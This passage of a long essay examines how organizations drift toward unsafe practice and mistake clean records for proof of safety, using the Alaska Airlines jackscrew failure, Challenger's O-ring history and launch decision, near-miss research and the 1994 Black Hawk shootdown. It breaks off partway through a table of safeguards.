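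The aircraft had its last end play check in September 1997. The first reading was 0.040 inch, the maximum allowed, and the inspector planned to replace the part. The mechanic later said he had never seen so much wear, even on aircraft three times as old. Three days later, a lead mechanic on another shift crossed out the plan and ordered a new measurement. Five readings gave 0.033 inch, and the aircraft went back into service.

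By the rules, this was acceptable. However, even a well-greased nut wears by about 0.001 inch per 1,000 flight hours, so the better reading would still have grown to nearly 0.043 inch by the next check, due in March 2000. The rule only required the part to be within limits that day, when it would have been more useful to check whether it would stay within them for another 9,550 hours. The nut failed 28 months and nearly 9,000 flight hours after the check.

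Dekker says that nobody broke any rules in extending the end play intervals. That may be true, but the airline did break its own maintenance procedure in 1997, when it switched to a different grease without the required signatures. The NTSB ruled out the new grease as a cause.

The long greasing interval did not wear out the nut by itself. According to the NTSB, grease remained effective for the full eight months on the airline's MD-80s, because otherwise the whole fleet would have shown excessive wear. The NTSB gave insufficient lubrication as the probable cause and the longer intervals as contributing factors. Mechanics had missed or botched at least the last greasing, four months before the crash. The mechanic responsible thought the job took about an hour, while the manufacturer estimated 4.5 person-hours. With a short interval, the old grease might have lasted until somebody did the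 job properly. The extensions removed that margin, and the longer interval between end play checks removed the chance to notice the wear. Rasmussen's account of layered defenses fits these facts better than a single slide toward the limit of safe operation.

Dekker also points out that staff file incident reports about departures from the current norm, so each approved extension reduces what they have to report. An end play check done 9,000 hours after the previous one would have been badly overdue in 1985 but early by late 1996.

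### Finding the boundary before crossing it

The main objection to the model is that people seldom know where the safety boundary is until they have crossed it. Nizar and colleagues accept this and build it into their simulation. A manager deciding whether to extend an interval can't see the boundary that a researcher draws on a diagram. After an accident, anyone can say that the organization had been approaching the boundary, so the model is easy to apply in hindsight but hard to test in advance.

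Rasmussen proposed making the limit of safe operation visible. He considered wider safety margins unreliable because people adapt to them and use them up, as he thought drivers did with anti-lock brakes. Under his proposal, staff must monitor the assumptions in a plant's risk analysis throughout the plant's life. If the analysis assumes that a backup pump works, somebody has to keep confirming that it does. Computer systems would alert managers when an assumption no longer held and give them an index of the current level of safety. He also expected this to save money, since a company that knows where the limit is can work closer to it.

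A risk analysis covers only the hazards that somebody has thought of, and Rasmussen himself called hazard identification "an art rather than a systematic science". *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) also describes measurement problems in software systems. Many useful signals in these systems are shares of a whole, such as the division of a team's effort between new features and maintenance. When one share rises, others must fall, so standard anomaly detection can confuse a harmless trade-off with growing risk. The software also changes so often that a monitoring model may be out of date before the rare event it was meant to predict occurs.

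On the MD-80, part of the boundary was already visible, because the manual gave a limit for end play. But the measurement could be wrong by as much as 0.030 inch, and mechanics did not have to record readings within the limit, so nobody could follow the trend. The NTSB recommended that airlines permanently track the wear rate of every screw assembly and that the FAA set an inspection interval that allows at least two opportunities to catch excessive wear. An airline can do this without knowing exactly when a nut will fail, because it needs only the wear rate and a cautious limit.

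Even then, the rate can change for unforeseen reasons. After the crash, the FAA cut the interval between end play checks to 2,000 hours, and the NTSB warned that this might still be too long. Two successive nuts on one Hawaiian Airlines DC-9 had worn at about 15 and 8 times the expected rate because grit from blasting work had got into the grease.

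## Why uneventful outcomes are mistaken for proof of safety

Alaska Airlines extended its maintenance intervals during years when none of its aircraft had crashed because of a worn screw. Such a record is evidence of safety, but usually much weaker evidence than the people who rely on it think.

### What a run of successes can rule out

The space shuttle completed 24 missions before the loss of Challenger on the 25th. Suppose that every flight had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in disaster, and that the outcome of one flight did not affect the next. The chance of surviving one flight is 0.99, so the chance of surviving 24 in a row is

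0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79

A program this dangerous would therefore have a perfect record after 24 flights about 79% of the time.

It is also possible to work backward, from the record to the risks that it rules out. If the chance of failure is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a run this good would happen only 5% of the time. For 24 flights,

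(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05

Taking the 24th root of both sides gives 1 − *p* ≈ 0.883, so *p* ≈ 0.117. A failure rate of almost 12% is still just compatible with 24 flights without a failure. The actual rate may well be far lower, but the flights alone can't rule out one this high.

A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper bound at roughly 3/*n*, which is 12.5% for 24 flights. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. The shortcut overstates the bound for very short runs and is accurate for long ones.

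| Successes in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of this record if the true rate is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 96% |
| 24 | 12% | 79% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | practically zero |

NASA declared the shuttle "fully operational" after only four launches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice*. A vehicle that failed on half its launches would still complete four launches without a failure about 6% of the time. Alaska Airlines used a similarly small sample, the records of five aircraft, to justify its longer interval between end play checks. Even if the airline had picked those aircraft at random and found no problems, about four in ten aircraft in the fleet could still have had one.

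### Managers' and engineers' estimates

The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his 1986 appendix to the presidential commission's report on Challenger, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. By the rule of three, NASA would need about 300,000 flights without a loss, or roughly 820 years of daily launches, to show from flights alone that the risk was this low.

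The 24 successful flights did little to settle the disagreement, because they were almost certain if the managers' figure was right and still 79% likely if the engineers' figure was. Someone who had thought the two figures equally plausible beforehand should have ended up only 56% confident in the managers' figure. A single loss, however, is a thousand times more likely on the engineers' figure than on the managers'.

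Better evidence was available from Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. The shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that Ullian's rockets were unmanned, and that for a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

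Engineers disagreed with one another as well as with management about the risk of a main engine failure. Management estimated it at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall center 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman made a rough estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, with only three of those failures in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission takes about 500 seconds, so this came to 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting problems that engineers knew about but had not solved.

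A very low figure for the risk of failure may also be plausible for one part but wrong for the whole vehicle. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that the shuttle Discovery had 1,232 parts that could each cause mission failure if they broke. If each part has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking, the chance that at least one breaks is about 1.2%, close to the engineers' figure for the whole vehicle.

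### Russian roulette and the meaning of "success"

NASA accepted seals in the booster rockets for flight even though seals had been damaged on earlier missions, and officials took the success of those missions as evidence of safety. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next". The comparison is slightly unfair to the officials, because a roulette player already knows the odds and learns nothing from surviving, while engineers who do not know the odds learn a little from every flight. But the officials discounted the damage, which was evidence of danger because the designers had not expected any and nobody fully understood its cause.

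Feynman also imagined a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. The bridge still stands, but an engineer who claimed a safety factor of three would be wrong, because the design allowed for no cracks.

A record can also stay clean because people change what counts as a failure. Feynman traced this in the turbine blades of a fuel pump in the main engine. NASA seems to have started with an FAA rule that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice the period to be certified. The FAA counted a cracked blade as a failure. NASA first applied the rule to components instead of whole engines, because it replaced so many parts between runs. It then set the blades' limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running. Inspectors had already found cracks at that point, so the factor of two was gone. About two-thirds of the blade sets that ran longer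 than this in tests had cracks.

Finally, officials argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure. Feynman noted that no engine had yet failed by that definition. He conceded that the argument might be correct, because inspecting the blades between flights is enough if cracks always grow slowly. The evidence for slow growth included three engines that had run for a long time with a few cracked blades without any blade breaking. Three engines are a small sample, and the new definition removed cracks from the record of failures when NASA needed to know how dangerous they were.

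### Fine-tuning the odds

The calculations so far assume that the risk stays the same, but people who take success as proof of safety may change it. In *Challenger*, Starbuck and Milliken (1988) contrast three theories of how a success affects the next attempt. The first is that success doesn't change the odds, as with coin tosses. The second is that success makes further success more likely, because it shows that the people and equipment are good. The third is that success makes further success less likely, because people relax and cut back on precautions, while a failure would have prompted them to make repairs.

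The belief that success demonstrates competence can contribute to a decline in safety. If a system keeps working, its precautions start to look excessive. Engineers and managers have different responsibilities and partly conflicting goals, so a safety margin that an engineer wants to keep may look like wasted money to a manager. After each success, another small saving seems safe. Starbuck and Milliken call this fine-tuning, and they argue that it lowers the probability of success and continues until a serious failure occurs.

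Suppose an organization starts with a 0.1% chance of failure per flight, and after every ten successful flights it makes a saving that doubles this chance. It has an 86% chance of completing 40 flights without a failure, by which time the risk on the next flight is 1.6%. It has a 53% chance of completing 60, and the risk on the 61st is 6.4%. After 60 flights without a failure, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the risk at 5%, which is too low because none of those flights took place under the organization's current practice. Similarly, if an organization has flown 24 times but only the last six flights followed its current rules, it has six relevant trials, and the upper bound is 39%.

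Feynman saw the same pattern in NASA's launch reviews. When engineers could not meet the original certification criteria on schedule, the criteria gradually became less strict, "often with apparently logical arguments", so that flights could still be certified in time.

Starbuck and Milliken claim that fine-tuning continues until something breaks. That is probably too strong as a general law, because Perrow's objection to accident studies also applies to it. Feynman also found a NASA group, the one that checked the shuttle's flight software, where standards did not seem to have slipped.

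### Experiments on near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert failure. They argue that people tend to count such events as successes. A near miss should instead be the warning that stops fine-tuning, since it reveals a danger without a disaster.

In their first study, they asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about the same as the successful one, and rated both significantly higher than the one whose mission failed. *Management Insights* (2008), a set of summaries for managers in the same journal, adds that participants considered the manager with the near miss more deserving of promotion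 than one who had made the same decisions and failed. An organization that promotes people on this basis will reward some of them for risky decisions that happened to turn out well.

In the second set of studies, participants made their own choices, and those who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option more often than those who did not. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that sensible learning from experience, of the kind the rule of three allows, did not account for the results. Participants felt safer but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. If this is right, reminding people of the calculated risk may do little good, because they may accept the number and still feel safe.

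Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, attributes the effect to base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to how often something fails in general. According to the theory he tested in four studies, people do this more when they think about a situation in concrete detail, because the particulars of the case then dominate their judgment.

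A near miss can mislead even experts. *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) describes research on hurricanes and floods in which both professional risk experts and members of the public behaved less protectively after a near miss. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) reports evidence that pilots judge past decisions partly by how they turned out, and so may take the wrong lesson from a close call.

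The effect is not universal, however. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, says that a narrow escape may make people more or less likely to prepare, depending partly on what kind of escape it was. An escape that looks like a disaster that almost happened is more likely to alarm people than one that looks like proof that the defenses held. She also cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina, and Hurricane Fran followed. Dow and Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect on evacuation and found no evidence of one.

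Organizations can influence whether people see a near miss as a warning or as proof of safety. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines do learn from near misses but may still become overconfident when they treat an averted collision as proof that their safety systems are satisfactory. Design World reports that the business professor Peter Madsen and his colleagues found that people at NASA recognized more near misses when leaders emphasized safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the project's importance.

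### When success justifies less checking

Success is a sound reason to relax a check if people learn the outcomes and have had enough trials for the harm they fear to show up. Weather forecasters come close to meeting these conditions. Chemical Processing's *Fight Over-Confidence* reports that their estimates of the chance of precipitation were almost exactly right across 150,000 three-day forecasts, and attributes this accuracy to immediate feedback. The article contrasts this with BP's refinery in Texas City, where a fire killed 15 people in 2005. Managers there changed jobs so often that they did not grasp the danger until it was too late.

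The number of trials needed before relaxing a check depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose an office spends $10 of staff time checking each invoice, and an uncaught error costs $1,000. The check pays for itself if it stops at least one error in every 100 invoices. If the check has found no errors in 300 invoices, the upper bound on how often it finds one is about 1%, and the office can reasonably switch to checking a sample. If an error cost $10 million, the office would need about three million invoices with no errors found.

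This assumes that the clerk looked carefully enough to catch every error. If a clerk catches only a share *c* of the errors, then after *n* checks that find nothing, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/(*c* × *n*). For 300 invoices, that is 1% with a perfect clerk and 5% with one who catches a fifth of the errors. If the clerk catches nothing, the clean record gives no information about the error rate, and the office should repair the check rather than drop it. Customers will complain about some of the wrong invoices, but a person who approves an AI agent's actions may never learn that one of them did harm.

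Past success is evidence of future safety only if conditions also stay much the same, and the shuttle's software kept changing. An independent group tested every new version as a skeptical customer would, and treated any error it found as very serious even though no shuttle had flown with it. Testing had found only about six such errors in the shuttle program's history, and some managers suggested cutting the expensive tests as unnecessary so late in the program. But new payloads kept bringing requests for changes, and even a small change in one part of the code could cause errors in another. Feynman advised saving money by making fewer changes and testing each one just as thoroughly.

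## How NASA came to accept O-ring damage before the Challenger launch

Fourteen of the 24 successful flights that NASA counted as evidence of safety came back with damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets' joints. By January 1986, when one joint failed and Challenger's crew of seven died, engineers and managers had spent four years explaining why the damage was acceptable. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructed those years in its June 1986 report.

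### A joint that opened under pressure

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. Each booster was a stack of steel cases full of propellant. At each joint, a tongue on the rim of one case fitted into a slot on the next. Two rubber O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the booster to seal the gap. Putty on the inner side shielded the rubber from burning gas.

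At ignition, the rising pressure should have forced the primary O-ring into the gap to seal it. If the primary failed, the secondary ring behind it should have sealed the gap. Workers at the launch site assembled the "field joints" between cases, and one of these joints failed on Challenger. A similar joint held the nozzle.

Thiokol's designers expected the joint to tighten under pressure. In a 1977 test with pressurized water, it opened instead, by as much as 0.052 inch. Thiokol doubted that this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, disagreed and drafted two memos, in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure" if the joint did not seal properly. The Commission found no reply to either memo.

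In 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the pressure passed about 40% of its maximum. That December they reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning that it had no reliable backup and its failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA required a backup, so the program needed a waiver, a formal decision to proceed without meeting a requirement. Headquarters signed one on March 28, 1983, a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed that the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases, and some documents at Thiokol and Marshall listed the joint as having a backup long afterward.

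### From no damage to acceptable damage

Only two of the first nine flights had O-ring damage, though the boosters from one of the nine sank before anyone could inspect them. Twelve of the next 15 flights had damage. Four flights did the most to change what damage NASA accepted.

| Flight | Damage | Explanation at the time | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas ate 0.053 inch into a primary ring in a field joint | Holes in the putty | Putty tests, but no mention in the top-level review before the next flight |
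| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion of primary rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Holes in the putty | NASA accepted that some erosion might recur |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot passed the primary rings in two field joints, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time | Exceptional cold in Florida | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inch and never sealed, and the secondary lost 0.032 inch | A leak test too weak to reveal a bad seal | A stronger leak test and a launch constraint |

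The leak test itself contributed to the O-ring damage. After assembling a joint, technicians pressurized the space between the two rings to check that they held. At low pressure the putty could hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. But the stronger test blew holes in the putty, and at ignition each hole could focus a jet of hot gas on the primary ring. The share of flights with nozzle-joint damage rose from 12% to 56% after the first increase and to 88% after the second. Thiokol and NASA knew this and accepted it because they wanted to be sure each ring could seal.

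At first, NASA accepted no O-ring damage. In March 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inch, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inch missing would still seal. That left a margin of about 5%. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, later told the Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half. He was comparing the worst damage yet seen in a field joint, 0.053 inch, with a test in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inch missing. The worst damage so far is a poor guide to the worst that can happen, and a ring from 51-B had already lost 0.171 inch, more than twice the latest model's predicted maximum.

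Mulloy said that the model applied only to rings that sealed, and that this ring never had. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why NASA still trusted its analysis of the field joint after its analysis of the nozzle joint had failed. Mulloy answered that a stronger leak test would have found the bad ring, and that the field joints were already getting that test.

After 51-B, Mulloy put a launch constraint on the nozzle joint. According to a 1980 Marshall letter, a constraint was to stay in force until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient grounds to conclude it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy treated the constraint as a duty to check, before each launch, that the latest damage fell within past experience. He waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

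In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problems in the tracking system, although its engineers were still looking for a fix. Brian Russell, who wrote the internal request, said Marshall's engineering director wanted old problems closed. When Rogers asked why Thiokol would close an unsolved problem, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he rejected the request, but staff mistakenly entered the problem as closed on January 23, 1986. Challenger flew five days later with no constraint or waiver on record.

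### Vaughan's sequence and her three causes

Vaughan found that the decisions about the boosters repeatedly followed five steps. A signal of danger appeared, NASA officially acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew.

The weeks after 41-B fit this sequence closely. Inspectors found charred rings in February 1984. Thiokol filed a problem report, Marshall began tracking the damage, and engineers compared the calculated erosion of 0.090 inch with the 0.095 inch tested. At the top-level review on March 30, NASA accepted the possibility of erosion, and the shuttle flew on April 6. Each acceptance became a precedent, so reviewers could next ask whether new damage was like the old damage instead of whether there should be any.

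Vaughan's first cause is what she calls the production of culture, the growth of a shared belief that the flaw was acceptable. In an interview with Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, she explains that engineers expected surprises because no ground test could reproduce all the forces of a flight. In *System Effects*, she gives three reasons why the warnings were also hard to interpret. Some signals were mixed, because flights without damage followed flights with it. Some seemed weak, because they came from conditions that looked unlikely to recur, such as the cold before 51-C. Eventually damage became so routine that it seemed to show the boosters were behaving as predicted.

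The second cause, the culture of production, is the wider assumptions about cost and schedule that managers and engineers shared. Engineers learned in their training to expect compromise. A booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on parachutes than on the joints. If the parachutes failed, the boosters sank and NASA lost expensive hardware, whereas eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences. The agency stopped flying to fix obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to fix an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

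Structural secrecy, her third cause, explains why nobody higher up intervened. Before each launch, a Flight Readiness Review passed evidence from the contractor through Marshall and the shuttle program office to headquarters. At the lowest level, engineers might argue all day over thick packages of charts, but the top review got two pages and ten minutes. After 51-C, an 18-page analysis that identified cold as a concern was cut to one chart that did not mention temperature. The program office also logged only anomalies, and the booster project had stopped classifying erosion as an anomaly.

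Vaughan overstates the case when she writes that everyone at NASA knew about the damage and its history. John Young, the chief astronaut, called the joint "the secret seal". NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told investigators that he would have insisted on a design change in 1982 if he had known that the backup was unreliable. But Vaughan is right on the narrower point that the seriousness of the problem could be lost as information moved up the hierarchy, even if nobody hid it.

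### The teleconference of January 27, 1986

The day before the launch, forecasters expected about 26°F at liftoff. On the coldest earlier flight, 51-C, the O-rings had been at 53°F. Thiokol's engineers were worried, and at about 8:45 that evening a teleconference began between Utah, Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Vaughan counts 34 participants. The Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative.

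Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialized in the seals, explained that cold rubber is harder and takes longer to move into the gap. The secondary ring was likely to work only in the first 0.17 second after ignition, before the joint had opened far. If the primary ring failed later than that, there might be no backup. Thiokol had tested how well the rubber followed metal surfaces as they moved apart. At 100°F it kept contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Boisjoly also described the black soot he saw between the rings after 51-C. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, then recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F.

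According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Thiokol had never before recommended against a launch, and it based its argument on data it had used to support earlier launches. Marshall's representatives noticed the inconsistency. Someone pointed out that soot had also passed the O-rings on flight 61-A, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that there had been much more soot on 51-C, but he could not quantify his concern when asked.

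George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. Other participants remembered him asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He told the Commission that he might have used some of those words but people had taken them out of context.

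Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for the booster program, at first supported his engineers. He then asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, said that they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Thompson used a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly used photographs of the soot, and they stopped when they saw that they were not persuading anyone. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

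Four Thiokol managers made the final decision. They reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the previous worst case and still seal, and that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary failed. But NASA had officially stopped counting on the secondary ring in 1982. At about 11 p.m., Kilminster told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol recommended launching.

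Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster motor project and was at Kennedy that night, kept arguing for a delay. He did not see how NASA could fly below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which the motor was qualified. Mulloy answered that this limit applied to the propellant's average temperature. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much propellant would hardly cool even after hours of extreme cold.

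Around 11:30 p.m., Mulloy told the shuttle program manager, Arnold Aldrich, that bad weather might prevent ships from recovering the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings because he considered that issue settled at his level. The air temperature was 36°F when Challenger lifted off the next morning, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The Commission lists the joint temperature as 31°F.

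### Who had to prove what

In an ordinary readiness review, Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund testified about the night before the launch: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He said he realized only days later that the roles had switched. Boisjoly also complained about the switch.

The burden of proof mattered because the evidence was inconclusive. If Thiokol had to show that the joint was safe at 26°F, the launch had to wait, but if it had to show that the joint would fail, the launch could go ahead. The engineers could not have met the second standard even with perfect foresight. Feynman, who sat on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints on Challenger did not fail, so proof that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong.

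No one at NASA had to announce this change, because Marshall's managers regularly challenged contractors' reasoning, and Hardy thought the discussion was much like many earlier ones. But the managers usually challenged arguments for flying, so when they challenged an argument for waiting in the same way, every gap in the evidence counted in favor of the launch.

### What the temperature data could have shown

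Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, asked what a statistician could have told the participants in the discussion before the launch. An important data set in that discussion covered only the seven flights with damage to field-joint O-rings. Plotted against temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, the damage formed a rough U shape, so temperature appeared to make no difference. The flights without damage were left out because people thought they held no information about the effect of temperature.

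Simonoff (1999) lists all 23 flights for which there are data.

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 ≈ 0.004

or about 1 in 250. This overstates the evidence a little, because it uses a dividing line that is easy to pick after seeing the data, but the pattern is strong.

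Logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how a probability changes with some other quantity, shows what the pattern implies for colder weather. Each flight had six primary O-rings in its field joints. Let *p* be the chance of damage to any one of them and *t* the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. The line that best fits Simonoff's data is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*t*

The estimated chance of damage to each O-ring was 5% at 70°F, 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F, the temperature at Challenger's launch. At that temperature, the expected number of damaged rings was about five out of six.

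A damaged ring can still seal, so Dalal and colleagues also estimated the risk that a field joint would fail catastrophically. They put it at at least 13% at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F. Waiting for a warmer day would have removed most of the danger, but launches in mild weather were dangerous too. A 2% risk is twice what NASA's working engineers gave Feynman as the risk of losing a shuttle from any cause.

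The 13% estimate is uncertain because it extends a curve 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, and the researchers already knew how the launch had ended. Aerossurance also questions how much of the data anyone had collected in one place by that night. Still, Thiokol's engineers did not need a precise figure to argue that nobody knew how the joint would behave so far outside experience. Dalal and colleagues argue that, because the seals behave partly at random, evidence could only have shown a probability of failure, not proved that the launch was unsafe.

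### Misconduct or mistake

The Rogers Commission put much of the blame on management. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers, at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". It also thought that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Commission found that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

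Vaughan had several reasons besides the managers' compliance with NASA's rules for rejecting the "amoral calculator" explanation. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves written the earlier assessments that accepted erosion. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked Feynman, also appeared in charts for other parts of the shuttle because a standard NASA procedure called for it. Launch delays were frequent, and the same booster engineers had once started a two-month delay. She also found the Commission's witnesses unrepresentative, because fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference and the Commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch.

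Some of Vaughan's corrections go too far. The Commission's chapter on the joint's history correctly quotes Ray's 1977 report as saying that "no change" was unacceptable, yet she accuses the Commission of misquoting him as calling the design unacceptable. She also argues that "catastrophe" in Boisjoly's 1985 memo was only a bureaucratic category, which NASA applied to more than 700 parts. But Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is hard to read as a formality.

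Her claim that managers followed the rules is only partly convincing. She is right that a NASA waiver was a signed document, not a way of ignoring a rule. But the Commission cites a requirement to report launch constraints to the shuttle program office, and it found no mention of this constraint or its waivers in any readiness briefing.

Boisjoly objected that Vaughan's account made the participants "sound like puppets". According to Aerossurance, McDonald's book *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* describes untruthful behavior by some people at NASA and Thiokol after the disaster. Such behavior damages their credibility, but people may lie about a mistake as readily as about a crime. Others suspected that Thiokol wanted to protect its bid for a new booster contract. That motive could also have pushed Thiokol to fix the O-ring problem, since Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might turn to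 a competitor if the company did not solve it. Nobody has proved the rumor of pressure from the White House.

The evidence favors Vaughan on the years up to early 1985, when engineers and managers accepted the damage together. Even the Commission concluded that the managers responsible for the boosters did not believe the O-ring risk was critical, which does not fit a knowing gamble. (The board that investigated the loss of Columbia in 2003 reached conclusions much like hers, but Vaughan, in *NASA Revisited*, recalls writing one of its chapters, so its support is not independent.)

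By late 1985, however, the people who worked most closely on the joint were losing the shared belief that O-ring damage was acceptable. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, told colleagues that the company should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals. He admitted that he had not told "the right people".

The Commission's emphasis on management is justified for the night before the launch. Thiokol's managers heard their engineers' objections, then reversed the company's recommendation against launching without polling them. William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it. A Marshall manager did ask on the conference call whether anyone disagreed, but Kilminster had already read Thiokol's new position to NASA, its customer, and none of his engineers spoke up.

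## How separate units drift apart: the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

The American military units that flew over northern Iraq in the early 1990s had much less contact with one another than NASA and its contractors, who at least reviewed the boosters together before each shuttle launch. Army helicopter crews, Air Force fighter pilots and radar controllers each adjusted their own way of working, and hardly anyone saw all the adjustments.

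### The morning of April 14, 1994

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies protected Kurdish refugees in northern Iraq by keeping Iraqi aircraft out of the area. In this operation, called Provide Comfort, Air Force fighters patrolled a no-fly zone. Army Black Hawk helicopters carried passengers and supplies for a coordination center at Zakhu, a town just inside the zone. An AWACS, a large aircraft with a powerful radar, circled over Turkey while its crew tracked coalition aircraft and warned them of threats.

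Two Black Hawks entered the zone that morning, checked in with the AWACS and landed at Zakhu. According to Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, the helicopters left about half an hour later for Irbil, a town deep inside the zone. The crews gave the AWACS controller the town's code name, Lima. He did not know which town that was, did not look it up, and went on thinking the helicopters were near the border.

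Two F-15 fighters entered the zone about an hour after the helicopters first did, to search for hostile aircraft before the day's other flights arrived. Around the same time, the Black Hawks flew behind mountains that blocked their signals, and the "H" that marked them as helicopters vanished from the AWACS screens. Two minutes after entering the zone, the lead F-15 pilot reported a low, slow radar contact, and the AWACS crew told him they had no radar contacts there. He queried the target electronically and got a friendly reply for about one second, then nothing. After his second report, a controller confirmed radar returns at that spot but did not mention friendly helicopters.

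Both pilots then flew past to identify the helicopters. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on their sides, which made them resemble Hinds, the Russian-built helicopters that Iraq flew. The lead pilot decided they were Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two". He later testified that he meant only that he could see two helicopters. Each pilot fired one missile, and all 26 people in the helicopters died.

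The AWACS crew had the information to prevent the shootdown. In *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reviewed the Air Force investigation. It found that the AWACS equipment began receiving the helicopters' identification signals again about seven minutes before the shootdown. The signals became more frequent and then were continuous for two minutes. Only in the last two minutes were the fighters and helicopters too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart.

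### How the safeguards lost their effect

Planners had expected friendly aircraft to meet in the zone and had provided several ways to keep them from shooting at each other.

| Safeguard | What the procedures required | What people did |
|---|---|---|
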